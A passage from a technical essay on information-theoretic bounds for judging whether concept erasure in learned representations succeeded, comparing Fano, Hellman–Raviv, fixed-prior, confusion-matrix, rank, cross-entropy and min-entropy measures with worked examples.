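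That may be true of unaltered representations, but it is weaker evidence about erased ones. A researcher who adjusts an erasure method until a probe's accuracy is near chance is selecting for low accuracy, and a representation with long shortlists would pass that test.

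## What goes wrong when the classes are unequal in size

When two classes are equally common and the best possible classifier is right only half the time, the representation carries no information about them. When one class is larger, the representation can carry information even if no classifier does better than always guessing the larger class. Suppose 1% of the people in a set of medical records have a certain illness. The vectors narrow the possible cases to 2% of the people, half of whom are ill. No classifier using these vectors can be more than 99% accurate, which is also the accuracy of calling everyone healthy. But an adversary could use the vectors to find every ill person by checking only that 2%.

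### Majority-level accuracy can leave most of the information in place

Write π for the share of the smaller class, and suppose the Bayes error is exactly π, so that no classifier beats always guessing the majority. The representation may then carry nothing at all, if the posterior equals the prior at every vector. The most it can carry follows from the Hellman–Raviv bound, with h(π) as the entropy of the label and π as the Bayes error:

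0 ≤ I(C;Z) ≤ h(π) − 2π.

The medical vectors reach the upper limit on information. In general, a representation that reaches this limit makes the two classes equally likely for a share 2π of the inputs and identifies the rest as members of the majority. Half of the uncertain inputs belong to the minority, so its overall frequency is π, as required. The Bayes error is also π, and the conditional entropy is 2π bits. Replacing the vectors of randomly chosen people with blanks can reduce the information to any amount between the limit and zero without changing the best achievable accuracy.

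| Minority share π | Best accuracy | Label entropy (bits) | Most information that can remain (bits) | Share of label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.88 | 0.28 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.06 | 75% |

Majority-level accuracy rules out residual information only when the classes are balanced (first row). The amount of information that could remain, measured in bits, is largest at π = 0.2. As a share of the label's entropy, it keeps growing as the minority class shrinks, and approaches 100%.

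Hu and Xing give a numerical example of each extreme for the case where the minority class makes up 40% of inputs. One classifier puts everything in the majority class, so its predictions carry no information about the true class. The other predicts the majority class for 20% of inputs, always correctly, and the minority class for the remaining 80%, correctly half the time. Both are 60% accurate, but the second classifier's predictions carry 0.171 bits.

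The problem does not depend on even odds. If 49% of the singled-out group had the illness instead of 50%, the best guess would be "healthy" for everybody, and the most accurate classifier would ignore the vectors. Using its full table of predictions would not lower the upper limit on the information either, because for two classes the limit that Hledík and colleagues derive from the best classifier's table is the same as the one from its error rate.

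Lowering a probe's accuracy to the majority class's share of the data therefore does not show that the concept is gone, even if no classifier can do better. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but an adversary may care mainly about the minority class. Hu and Xing make a similar point about medical diagnosis, where a false alarm is tolerable but a missed illness is not.

### When Fano's bound is negative

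When classes are unequal, Fano's inequality never overstates the information, but it often fails to guarantee any even when some is demonstrably there. In a binary problem, its lower bound is h(π) − h(e), which is zero for any probe with majority-level accuracy and negative for a probe that does somewhat worse. A negative bound is correct but uninformative, since mutual information can't be below zero.

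With more than two classes, the bound can be negative even for a probe that beats the majority guess. Take a concept with four classes whose frequencies are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. The label entropy is 1.368 bits. At the majority-level accuracy of 60%, Fano's bound is

1.368 − h(0.4) − 0.4 × log 3 = 1.368 − 0.971 − 0.634 = −0.237 bits.

The probe would have to reach about 69.6% accuracy, nearly ten points above the majority share, before the bound became positive. Polyanskiy and Wu prove an inequality that explains the negative value:

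H(C) ≤ h(p_max) + (1 − p_max) log(M − 1),

with equality only if all classes other than the largest are equally common. At majority-level accuracy, Fano's bound is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, so it is never positive.

The bound is loose here because Fano's worst case, in which the error is spread evenly over the wrong classes at every vector, cannot occur. At an error of 0.2, each of the three wrong classes would have a probability of 6.7%. Every class would then average at least 6.7% across the data, but the rarest class makes up only 2% of it. Nagase and Sagawa (2025) note the same obstacle in *Thermodynamic optimization of finite-time feedback protocols for Markov jump systems*.

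A more serious mistake is to use the formula for balanced classes, which replaces H(C) with log M. For a concept split 90/10, a probe that always guesses the majority class has an error of 0.1, so the balanced formula gives 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits. But the probe's predictions carry no information about the concept, and the label has only 0.469 bits of entropy.

### A bound from chance agreement

Han and Verdú (1994), in *Generalizing the Fano Inequality*, derived several lower bounds that do not require equally common classes. One of them compares the probe's accuracy with its chance agreement, which is the accuracy it would have if its predictions kept their frequencies but were independent of the labels. Writing a for the accuracy and q for the chance agreement,

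I(C;Z) ≥ d(a‖q), where q = Σ P(C = c) P(Ĉ = c).

The sum runs over all classes c, and d is the binary relative entropy.

The derivation uses the same shuffling argument as for balanced concepts earlier, and only the rate of matches on the shuffled pairs changes. A shuffled pair has label c and prediction c with probability P(C = c) P(Ĉ = c), and summing over c gives the match rate q. This rate is 1/M for balanced classes whatever the probe predicts, but for unequal classes it depends on how often the probe predicts each class.

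Suppose 10% of a set of biographies are about women, and a gender probe is 90% accurate and predicts "woman" 10% of the time. Fano's bound is h(0.1) − h(0.1) = 0. The chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so

I(C;Z) ≥ d(0.9‖0.82) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.82) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.18) = 0.121 − 0.085 = 0.036 bits.

The same accuracy gives different bounds for probes that predict "woman" more or less often:

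| Biographies predicted "woman" | Women correctly identified | Chance agreement | Minimum information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| 5% | 25% | 86% | 0.010 |
| 10% | 50% | 82% | 0.036 |
| 20% | 100% | 74% | 0.116 |

All four probes are 90% accurate. The last row gives the highest possible rate of predicting "woman" at that accuracy. This rate occurs in the worst-case representation from the beginning of this section, where the true information is 0.269 bits.

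A probe can be less accurate than the majority guess and still prove that information remains. If it predicts "woman" for 25% of the biographies, including all those about women, its accuracy is 85% and its chance agreement is 70%, which together guarantee at least 0.088 bits. Avitan and colleagues' score, which subtracts the majority baseline from the accuracy, would be negative for this probe.

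Researchers who report accuracies on unequal classes often disagree about what counts as chance. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space* describes two dummy classifiers that could define it. One always picks the most frequent class, and the other picks classes at random with the frequencies of the training set. For a 90/10 split they score 90% and 82%, so a decoder's apparent improvement over chance depends on which one is used. Han and Verdú's bound doesn't require this choice, because the probe's predictions determine the chance agreement.

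If a paper reports only the accuracy and the class frequencies, q is unknown, but it cannot exceed p_max, because a prediction made without the vector cannot beat the majority guess. Expanding the relative entropy gives

d(a‖q) = a log(1/q) + (1 − a) log(1/(1 − q)) − h(a).

Dropping the middle term, which is never negative, and replacing q with p_max gives the bound (1 − e) log(1/p_max) − h(e). This is the form in Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook, which still worked with a thousand rare professions in the previous section. The two changes weaken the bound only slightly when every class is small, but a great deal when one class is large. For the 90/10 probe, the bound is −0.33 bits, because the dropped term alone is 0.25 bits.

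The shuffling argument also works with scores other than whether the guess succeeded. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) allows any score between 0 and 1. For the gender probe, we can count only correctly identified women. These are 5% of the real pairs but would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the shuffled ones, so the vectors carry at least d(0.05‖0.01) = 0.060 bits. The researcher should choose the score before looking at the test results. Using the full table of the probe's predictions against the labels would raise the lower bound to 0.090 bits.

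### The tightest bound for known class frequencies

Ho and Verdú found the highest conditional entropy that is compatible with both a given error and given class frequencies. Subtracting it from H(C) gives the fixed-prior bound, the strongest lower bound on the information that anyone can obtain from these two facts alone. Sakai (2018), in *Fano-Type Inequalities Based on General Conditional Information Measures over Countably Infinite Alphabets*, extends the result to classifiers that return a list of guesses. A probe that returns one guess is the case of list size 1, for which the calculation has four steps:

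1. Sort the class frequencies from largest to smallest. If the largest is at least 1 − e, the bound is zero.
2. Otherwise, raise the largest frequency to 1 − e.
3. Lower the others until they add up to e, by cutting the largest of them down to a common height and leaving those already below that height unchanged.
4. Subtract the entropy of the new distribution from H(C).

If p₁, p₂, … are the sorted frequencies and the third step changes classes 2 to K, the common height is

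w = (p₁ + … + p_K − (1 − e)) / (K − 1),

where K is the largest number for which w is less than p_K.

For frequencies of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and an error of 0.2, the second step raises 0.6 to 0.8. The other three add up to 0.4 and must fall to 0.2. With K = 2 the common height is 0.1, which is below 0.3. With K = 3 it would be 0.09, which is not below 0.08, and K = 4 fails in the same way. Only the second class therefore changes, and the new distribution is 0.8, 0.1, 0.08 and 0.02. Its entropy is 0.994 bits, so

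I(C;Z) ≥ 1.368 − 0.994 = 0.374 bits,

compared with 0.329 from Fano's inequality.

| Accuracy | Fano's bound (bits) | Fixed-prior bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.237 | 0 |
| 65% | −0.121 | 0.059 |
| 70% | 0.011 | 0.139 |
| 80% | 0.329 | 0.374 |
| 90% | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| 95% | 1.002 | 1.002 |

The fixed-prior bound becomes positive when the accuracy exceeds the majority class's share. The two bounds are equal for error rates up to 6%, because spreading the error evenly then puts at most 2% on each wrong class, and the rarest class's share is at least that large.

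Sakai's proof uses majorization, which compares how concentrated two distributions are. One distribution majorizes another if, for every k, its k largest entries add up to at least as much as the other's k largest. A distribution that majorizes another never has higher entropy.

Suppose we sort the posterior at each vector from largest to smallest and average the sorted posteriors over all vectors. Sorting doesn't change entropy, and entropy is concave, so H(C|Z), the average entropy of the posteriors, is at most the entropy of the averaged distribution. The largest entry of this distribution is 1 − e*, which is at least 1 − e. The distribution also majorizes the prior, because the k most common classes overall cannot have more probability at any vector than the k most likely classes at that vector. Among all distributions that meet these two conditions, the four steps give the least concentrated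 one, which has the highest entropy. Like Fano's bound, the result holds for the error of any probe.

A representation with two vectors shows that the bound of 0.374 bits cannot be improved. The posterior is 0.8, 0.1, 0.08 and 0.02 for 71.4% of inputs, and the first two entries are swapped for the other 28.6%. These posteriors average to class frequencies of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. The best guess is wrong 20% of the time, and the conditional entropy is 0.994 bits.

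The fixed-prior bound also works with rare classes. For the previous section's 28 common and thousand rare professions, it gives 2.52 bits at 70% accuracy without merging classes, because the third step does not change the rare classes.

Knowing the class frequencies does not help with the 90/10 gender probe. Its accuracy equals the majority share, which a probe could match without using the vectors by always predicting the majority class, so the fixed-prior bound must be zero. The chance-agreement bound is higher here only because it also uses the frequencies of the predictions. If the gender probe were 95% accurate and still predicted "woman" 10% of the time, the chance-agreement bound would be 0.109 bits and the fixed-prior bound 0.183 bits. Both bounds are valid, so a researcher can report the larger.

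### Balanced accuracy

When classes are unequal, many researchers report balanced accuracy instead. *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies* defines it for two classes as the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. With more classes, it is the average of the per-class accuracies. Always guessing the majority class scores 50% for two classes, however unequal they are. The gender probe correctly identifies 50% of the women and 94.4% of the men, so its balanced accuracy is 72.2%.

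This is the accuracy that the probe would have in a population with equally common classes, provided the vectors within each class had the same distribution as before. Fano's inequality for a balanced binary concept then gives 1 − h(0.278) = 0.148 bits. This is a lower bound on I_balanced, the information that the vectors would carry about the concept in the reweighted population, but not on I(C;Z) in the actual population. If the representation consisted only of the probe's predictions, it would carry just 0.090 bits about gender in the actual population. The difference can be much larger. A representation that fully determines a concept with a 99/1 class split carries 1 bit in the reweighted population and 0.08 bits in the actual one.

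We can convert from one population to the other because mutual information is concave in the prior if the distribution of vectors within each class stays fixed. Polyanskiy and Wu give three proofs of this, and one fits the gender example well. Suppose we choose each biography in two stages. With probability 0.2, we draw from a pool in which half the biographies are about women, and otherwise from a pool in which all are about men. Overall, 10% are then about women, as required.

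When the pool a biography came from is known, the vector provides an average of I_balanced bits about gender for the mixed pool and none for the all-male pool, where gender is already certain. The average over both pools is 0.2 × I_balanced. The vector provides at least this much information about gender when the pool is unknown. Because the pool affects the vector only through gender, the chain rule implies that this information equals the vector's information about the pool, which cannot be negative, plus its information about gender once the pool is known.

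The same construction works for any number of classes. If π_min is the frequency of the rarest class, a share Mπ_min of the population can come from a pool with equal classes, and the rest from a pool with whatever is left over. Therefore

I(C;Z) ≥ M π_min I_balanced.

For the gender probe, the factor is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the vectors carry at least 0.2 × 0.148 = 0.030 bits in the actual population. This is slightly less than the 0.036 bits from chance agreement. Balanced accuracy gives the larger bound for the probe in the last row of the earlier table, which identifies every woman. Its balanced accuracy of 94.4% guarantees at least 0.138 bits, compared with 0.116 from chance agreement.

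A very rare class makes the converted bound weak. In the four-class example the factor is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, so perfect balanced accuracy would guarantee 2 bits in the reweighted population but only 0.16 bits in the actual one. Merging the two rarest classes raises the factor to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and perfect balanced accuracy would then guarantee 0.3 × log 3 = 0.48 bits.

Concavity also gives an upper limit if we exchange the roles of the two populations. A share 1/(M p_max) of the balanced population can come from a pool with the actual class frequencies, so

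I(C;Z) ≤ M p_max I_balanced.

The information is therefore zero in one population exactly when it is zero in the other. If no classifier of any kind can exceed 50% balanced accuracy on a binary concept, the vectors carry no information about it at any class frequencies. However, the vectors can carry information even when no classifier's ordinary accuracy can exceed the majority share. In the medical example, no classifier can exceed 99% accuracy, but calling everyone in the singled-out group ill gives a balanced accuracy of 99.5%.

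When the classes are unequal, a probe trained for ordinary accuracy may learn to predict only the majority class. Its balanced accuracy will then be 50%, no matter how much information the vectors contain. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space* corrects for unequal classes in both training and evaluation. An erasure test needs both corrections for the same reason.

Balanced accuracy is also harder to measure precisely. If 1% of 10,000 test examples belong to the minority class, half of the score depends on 100 examples. If a probe correctly identifies 50 of them, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its accuracy on that class is about 40% to 60%, which makes its balanced accuracy uncertain by about five points in either direction.

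## Tighter bounds from the rest of the probe's output

Accuracy measures only how often a probe's predictions are right. Most probes also output the predicted class, a ranking of the others and a probability for each class. All of this is computed from Z, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot carry more information about the concept than Z does. Using it can raise the lower bound on the residual information, often by a large factor. An upper bound still requires knowing something about the best possible classifier.

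### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix shows how often each prediction occurs with each true class. It determines I(C;Ĉ), which is at most I(C;Z). Zheng and Benjamini credit a 1997 paper by Treves with first using this quantity as a lower bound, and the bound is now common in studies that decode brain activity.

The gender probe from the previous section, which is 90% accurate when 10% of the biographies are about women, has this matrix:

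| | Predicted "woman" | Predicted "man" |
|---|---|---|
| About a woman | 5% | 5% |
| About a man | 5% | 85% |

If the predictions were independent of the labels, the four shares would be 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Each cell contributes its actual share times the logarithm of the actual share over the independent one:

I(C;Ĉ) = 0.05 log(0.05/0.01) + 2 × 0.05 log(0.05/0.09) + 0.85 log(0.85/0.81) = 0.116 − 0.085 + 0.059 = 0.090 bits.

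For the same probe, chance agreement guaranteed only 0.036 bits, and accuracy alone guaranteed none. The gain can be larger with more classes if the errors follow a pattern. In the four-profession example, where the probe confuses nurses only with doctors and lawyers only with judges, the matrix gives the full 1.119 bits, while Fano's inequality gives 0.643.

This calculation requires the true frequencies, but a test set supplies only counts. Using the counts directly in the formula gives the plug-in estimate, which is too high on average. Even when predictions and labels are independent, chance makes some combinations more common than expected, and the formula treats every such deviation as information.

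Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the bias from a classical result: the plug-in entropy of a variable with r values is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats for n examples. Mutual information equals H(C) + H(Ĉ) − H(C,Ĉ). With M classes, the first two entropies are each too low by (M − 1)/(2n), and the joint entropy, which has M² cells, is too low by (M² − 1)/(2n). The mutual information is therefore too high by

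(M − 1)²/(2n) nats.

For two classes and 10,000 test examples, this bias is a negligible 0.00007 bits. For 28 classes, it is 729/(2n) nats, or about 526/n bits. A probe that guessed professions at random would therefore appear to carry 0.053 bits with 10,000 examples and 0.26 bits with 2,000.

Subtracting the bias corrects the estimate's average but does not remove its random variation. When predictions and labels are independent, 2n times the uncorrected estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (M − 1)² degrees of freedom. This result comes from Wilks' theorem, which Bâ connects to the bias. For 28 classes and 10,000 examples, the uncorrected estimate must exceed 0.057 bits to be significant at the 5% level. For the gender probe, the standard error is about 0.006 bits with 10,000 examples, so a one-sided 95% lower limit would be about 0.081 bits.

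The formula assumes that every cell of the matrix can occur. In the four-profession example only eight of the sixteen can, so the true bias is a ninth of what the formula gives. Subtracting the full amount makes the bound lower than necessary, which is safe. *Internal Planning in Language Models* uses the plug-in estimate, typically with a similar correction, and reports very small errors because its experiments could generate far more samples than the variables had values. Researchers with a fixed set of labelled examples can't generate more.

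### Ranked guesses

If a probe ranks the classes, a researcher can check how often the true class is among its first L choices. This share is called top-L accuracy. Let e_L be the probability that the true class is missing from the list. Fano's inequality for lists is

H(C|Z) ≤ h(e_L) + (1 − e_L) log L + e_L log(M − L).

As in the earlier proof, someone who has seen the list asks two questions, first whether the true class is on it, and then which of the L listed or M − L unlisted classes it is. Sakai traces the idea to Ahlswede, Gács and Körner. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) proves a slightly weaker version with log M in place of log(M − L).

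Suppose a probe for 28 equally common professions names the right one 30% of the time and has it among its first five choices 80% of the time. The first figure alone guarantees 0.60 bits. The second guarantees

4.81 − h(0.2) − 0.8 log 5 − 0.2 log 23 = 4.81 − 0.72 − 1.86 − 0.90 = 1.32 bits.

Using both figures is better still. The true class is the first choice with probability 0.3, one of the next four with probability 0.5, and one of the other 23 with probability 0.2. The conditional entropy is then at most

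H(0.3, 0.5, 0.2) + 0.5 log 4 + 0.2 log 23 = 1.49 + 1 + 0.90 = 3.39 bits,

which leaves at least 1.42 bits of information. Top-10 accuracy would also have exposed the representation that leaves ten candidates for every person, because it would be 100% and guarantee all 1.49 bits.

The list inequality still holds for unequal classes, with H(C) replacing log M in the conversion to information. When the class frequencies are known, Sakai's theorem gives the tightest version. Its bound comes from raising the smallest ones among the L largest frequencies to a common value, until those L frequencies sum to the top-L accuracy, and lowering the rest as in the single-guess version.

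A researcher can go further and use the whole distribution of ranks, as Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, did in 1951. His subjects guessed the next letter of a text and kept guessing until they were right. Anyone who knows the preceding text and the subject's order of guessing can recover the letter from the number of guesses it took. In probing terms, once Z is known, the rank R of the true class and the class itself determine each other, so

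H(C|Z) = H(R|Z) ≤ H(R).

Shannon's subject, knowing the preceding 100 letters, guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80% of the time. With 27 symbols, Fano's inequality would put the entropy at no more than 1.66 bits per letter. The distribution of the number of guesses needed lowered this upper bound to 1.3 bits.

Ranks also need less data to estimate than a confusion matrix. With 28 classes, there are 28 frequencies to estimate instead of 784, and the bias in H(R) is about 19/n bits, compared with 526/n for the matrix.

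Shannon also used the ranks to derive a lower bound on the conditional entropy, obtaining 0.6 bits per letter. That proof requires an ideal predictor, which always ranks the letters from most to least probable. He acknowledged that his subjects were not ideal but argued from rough calculations that the bound was loose enough to compensate. For a probe on erased vectors, such an argument would assume that the probe is close to the best possible, which is what the experiment is meant to establish.

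Lists can also vary in size. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to build, for each input, a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, point out that this is equivalent to list decoding with lists of varying size, and derive a version of Fano's inequality that averages the logarithm of the size. Suppose the vectors determine the profession for half the people and leave ten equally likely candidates for the rest. The top-1 accuracy is 55%, which guarantees 1.67 bits, and the ranks guarantee 2.39 bits. Sets that contain one class for the first half and ten for the second guarantee 4.81 − 0.5 log 10 = 3.15 bits, which is the true value, because their size shows when the probe is reliable, information that accuracy and ranks don't provide.

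### Predicted probabilities

A probe that outputs probabilities shows its reliability for every input. As Pimentel and colleagues argued, its cross-entropy is at least H(C|Z), so

I(C;Z) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy.

At each vector, the excess is the relative entropy Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)) between the true posterior p and the probe's probabilities q. For English parts of speech, this bound guarantees 3.38 bits, and a probe would need an accuracy of about 97.9% for Fano's inequality to guarantee as much. The cross-entropy must be measured on held-out examples, because a large probe can memorise its training labels and bring the training cross-entropy close to zero. The formula would then give a value close to H(C), even if the vectors were pure noise.

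The bound helps most when the probe's certainty varies across inputs. Representation B allows 80% accuracy, and Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.278 bits from that accuracy. Suppose a probe gives 0.99 to the right class for the 60% of inputs that determine it and 0.5 to each class for the rest. Its cross-entropy is 0.6 × 0.0145 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.409 bits, so the guarantee rises to 0.591 bits, just below the true 0.6.

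Badly chosen probabilities can make the bound looser than the one from accuracy. In representation A, the more likely class has probability 0.8 at every vector. The table shows how the bound changes when a probe always picks that class but gives it a different probability.

| Probability given to the predicted class | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.854 | 0.146 |
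| 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0.90 | 0.786 | 0.214 |
| 0.95 | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| 0.99 | 1.340 | −0.340 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row, so one in five predictions is wrong. Each wrong prediction made with 99% confidence adds 6.6 bits to the total log loss, so the bound in the last row is correct but too loose to be useful.

Recalibrating the probabilities on separate validation data fixes this, and every row then matches the second. The bound remains valid after any such adjustment because it holds for any probabilities computed from Z. Mixing in a little of the prior also limits the loss from rare, extremely confident mistakes. Replacing q with 0.99q plus 0.01 times the prior raises the cross-entropy by at most 0.0145 bits and, for a balanced binary concept, caps the loss on any single example at about 7.6 bits.

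Correia and colleagues derive a bound that is provably tighter than cross-entropy. It compares how often the prediction set contains the true class with the probability the probe assigns to the set. If these two values differ, part of the cross-entropy must come from inaccurate probabilities, so the bound subtracts the binary relative entropy between the two values. For the overconfident probe in the last row, with sets that contain only the predicted class, the relative entropy is d(0.8‖0.99) = 0.618 bits. Subtracting it from the cross-entropy of 1.340 bits gives 0.722 bits, which is the true conditional entropy.

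The bounds from accuracy, confusion matrices and ranks are all special cases of the cross-entropy bound. If a researcher replaces the probe's output with 1 − e for the predicted class and e/(M − 1) for each of the others, the cross-entropy is h(e) + e log(M − 1), and the result is Fano's inequality. Using the share of each true class among the examples with a given prediction gives I(C;Ĉ), and using the frequency of each rank gives Shannon's bound. Estimating these frequencies on validation data and the cross-entropy on test data avoids the upward bias of the confusion matrix, because errors in the frequencies then raise the cross-entropy and so lower the bound. The researcher should first add a small count to each cell, because a combination missing from the validation data could otherwise make the cross-entropy infinite.

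In *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024) tested estimates of this kind on synthetic data with known mutual information. They study whether a computer system's observable behaviour, such as its response times, reveals secrets. One of their methods treats the classifier's error as the Bayes error and takes the midpoint between Fano's lower limit and the upper limit made of line segments. They found that this method overestimates mutual information when the classes are unequal in size. When the minority class makes up 30% of the data and there is no leak, the limits are 0 and 0.28 bits, so the midpoint is 0.14 bits.

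Their other method uses predicted probabilities. With TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tables of data, and isotonic calibration, the average error was about 0.3% of the label's entropy on balanced data without noise. With 50% label noise, the error rose to 21%, but two other calibration methods kept it to about 7%. With another set of models, calibration sometimes led to overestimates when there was little or no leak. MINE, a neural estimator of mutual information and a common alternative to classifiers, generalised worst across their tests.

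The formula they give for this method is an estimate, not a bound, because it averages the entropy of the predicted probabilities without comparing them with the true labels. The estimate agrees with the bound when the probabilities are calibrated, but overconfidence raises the estimate and lowers the bound. For the probe that always gives 0.99 in representation A, the predictions have an entropy of 0.081 bits, so the formula gives 0.919 bits of information, more than three times the true 0.278.

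### Min-entropy and other orders

Another response to the gap between accuracy and mutual information is to report a measure that accuracy determines exactly. Min-entropy, written H_∞, depends only on the best guess. Before Z is known it is log(1/p_max). After Z is known, as Sason and Verdú show, it is log(1/(1 − e*)). The reduction is

H_∞(C) − H_∞(C|Z) = log((1 − e*)/p_max).

*Beyond Epsilon* (2026) calls this min-entropy leakage. If the best achievable accuracy on a balanced binary concept is 80%, the leakage is log 1.6 = 0.678 bits, so seeing the vector makes a correct guess 1.6 times as likely. An ordinary probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on the leakage, log((1 − e)/p_max), which is exact if the probe is the Bayes classifier.

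*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) says Geoffrey Smith proposed the measure because mutual information gives the average number of leaked bits, while a security analyst may want to know an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. The measure also limits what attackers with other goals can gain, through a result the paper describes and researchers call the "miracle" theorem. A gain function assigns a reward to each combination of an attacker's action and the true secret. For any gain function and any prior, seeing the vector multiplies the attacker's expected reward by at most the factor by which it multiplies the chance of a correct guess when all classes are equally common. If no classifier can exceed 56% accuracy on a balanced binary concept, seeing the vector can increase any attacker's expected reward by at most 12%.

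However, min-entropy depends only on the best guess. Representations A and B both leak 0.678 bits, although B carries more than twice as much mutual information as A. When classes are unequal, zero leakage does not imply independence. In the medical records where the vectors narrow the ill 1% of people down to a group of 2%, the best accuracy equals the majority share. The leakage is therefore zero, but the mutual information is 0.06 bits. An analyst who wants to cover every prior should report the leakage when ill and healthy people are equally common, which is 0.99 bits.

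The measure also lacks some convenient properties. *Beware of Greeks bearing entanglement?* (2022) notes that it is not symmetric. In the medical example, the vector leaks nothing about the illness, but the illness leaks 0.015 bits about whether the vector is in the flagged group. The chain rule fails too, so a researcher cannot add the information about a person's field to the information about their profession within that field to get the total.

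*Bayes Security* (2020) warns that measures based on the chance of guessing correctly behave very differently from measures based on the chance of error, despite their similarity. For example, if the best accuracy on 28 equally common professions is 10%, the vector multiplies the chance of success by 2.8 but reduces the chance of error by only 7%.

Min-entropy and Shannon entropy are two members of a family introduced by Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi entropy of order α is

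H_α(C) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ P(c)^α.

It becomes Shannon entropy as α approaches 1 and min-entropy as α goes to infinity, with likely classes counting for more at higher orders. Sason and Verdú use a conditional version due to Suguru Arimoto and extend both sides of the diagram to it. Their version of Fano's inequality is

H_α(C|Z) ≤ log M − d_α(e*‖1 − 1/M),

where d_α is the Rényi counterpart of binary relative entropy. For e* ≤ ½, their counterpart to the Hellman–Raviv bound is

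H_α(C|Z) ≥ (α/(1 − α)) log(1 + (2^(1/α) − 2) e*).

For a balanced binary concept with a Bayes error of 0.2, representation A has the least information at every order and B has the most:

| Order α | Information in A (bits) | Information in B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.278 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.573 | 0.660 |
| ∞ (min-entropy) | 0.678 | 0.678 |

As the Bayes error approaches zero, the ratio of the upper to the lower bound on conditional entropy goes to infinity for Shannon entropy, but approaches 1.71 at order 2 and 1.23 at order 4. Higher orders also reduce the problem of rare classes. When the order α is above 1, the conditional entropy goes to zero as the error does, even if the number of classes grows exponentially, which is not true of Shannon entropy.

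The interval narrows because the measure becomes more like accuracy, so a narrow interval at order 4 gives little evidence about whether the vectors resemble A or B. Values at different orders are also not comparable, so a guaranteed 0.444 bits at order 2 does not guarantee 0.444 bits of mutual information. These inequalities are more useful for bounding an attacker's success when something other than a probe has already limited the information. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) uses the Rényi form of Fano's inequality this way.

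### An estimate for randomly sampled classes

Zheng and Benjamini replace the bounds with a single estimate, which requires strong assumptions. In the brain-imaging experiments they consider, a researcher draws k stimuli, such as photographs, at random from a large population and trains a classifier to tell which one a person saw. They estimate the information that brain activity carries about a stimulus from the whole population, so this information can exceed log k.

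Their theorem concerns the best possible classifier for k random stimuli, with its accuracy averaged over the draws. As the number of dimensions grows while the information I stays fixed, this accuracy approaches

∫ φ(z − c) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz, with c = √(2I) and I in nats,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The formula describes a contest between k normally distributed scores. The correct stimulus has a score with mean c, the others have mean zero, and the classifier is right when the correct one scores highest. To estimate the information, the researcher finds the c that matches the measured accuracy and computes c²/2.

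They tested the method on simulated data with ten input dimensions, ten binary responses and k = 20. As the true information rose from 0 to 4 nats, the estimates from Fano's inequality and the confusion matrix levelled off near log 20, or 3.0 nats, which neither can exceed. The new estimate stayed close to the true value and was slightly too high only at the top of the range.

In a simulation with three dimensions and a true information of 0.8 nats, however, a simple nonparametric estimate did best, and Zheng and Benjamini describe their own as "not effective". With 50 dimensions, the nonparametric methods were extremely biased. In another test, with 80,000 observations in total, Zheng and Benjamini varied k from 5 to 80 and found bias at both ends of the range.

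The derivation needs the classifier's log-likelihood scores to be jointly normal in the limit, which is plausible when many nearly independent components each contribute a little. Even long vectors may not meet this condition, because the data may lie close to a low-dimensional surface, and the estimate can then be too high or too low. This is a particular concern after erasure, because the remaining concept information may be confined to a few directions. Zheng and Benjamini suggest repeating the calculation on random subsets of the classes. If the estimate rises or falls systematically with the number of classes k, the method is unsuitable.

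The classes must also be random draws from a population. Zheng and Benjamini give three species of iris as an example where this makes no sense, and it makes no sense for gender or part of speech either. For a balanced binary concept and 80% accuracy, the formula gives 1.02 bits, which exceeds the label's entropy of 1 bit. The method could suit a probe that identifies who wrote a text, if the researcher sampled the writers at random from a large pool. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, 2017) relies on the same sampling assumption to predict how accuracy will fall as the number of classes grows.

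### Which one to use

A researcher with access to the probe should compare the cross-entropy of several sets of probabilities on validation data: the recalibrated output, the frequencies from the confusion matrix, the frequencies of the ranks, and the constant probabilities that reproduce Fano's inequality. The researcher should then evaluate the set with the lowest cross-entropy once on the test data. The bound to report is H(C) minus the test cross-entropy, with an allowance for sampling error.

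For a reader with only published results, a full confusion matrix is the best choice if the test examples far outnumber its cells, and the reader should subtract the bias. Otherwise, top-1 and top-L accuracies together are better than either alone. If the paper gives only an accuracy and the class frequencies, the fixed-prior bound is the strongest available.

Min-entropy leakage is appropriate when the harm comes from a single correct guess, and the report should name the measure so that readers don't mistake it for mutual information. Zheng and Benjamini's method is worth using only if the classes are sampled at random from a large population and the estimate stays stable as the number of classes changes. Even then, it can't support a claim that erasure succeeded, because a poor classifier makes the estimate too low.

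## Converting published erasure results into bits and back into accuracy

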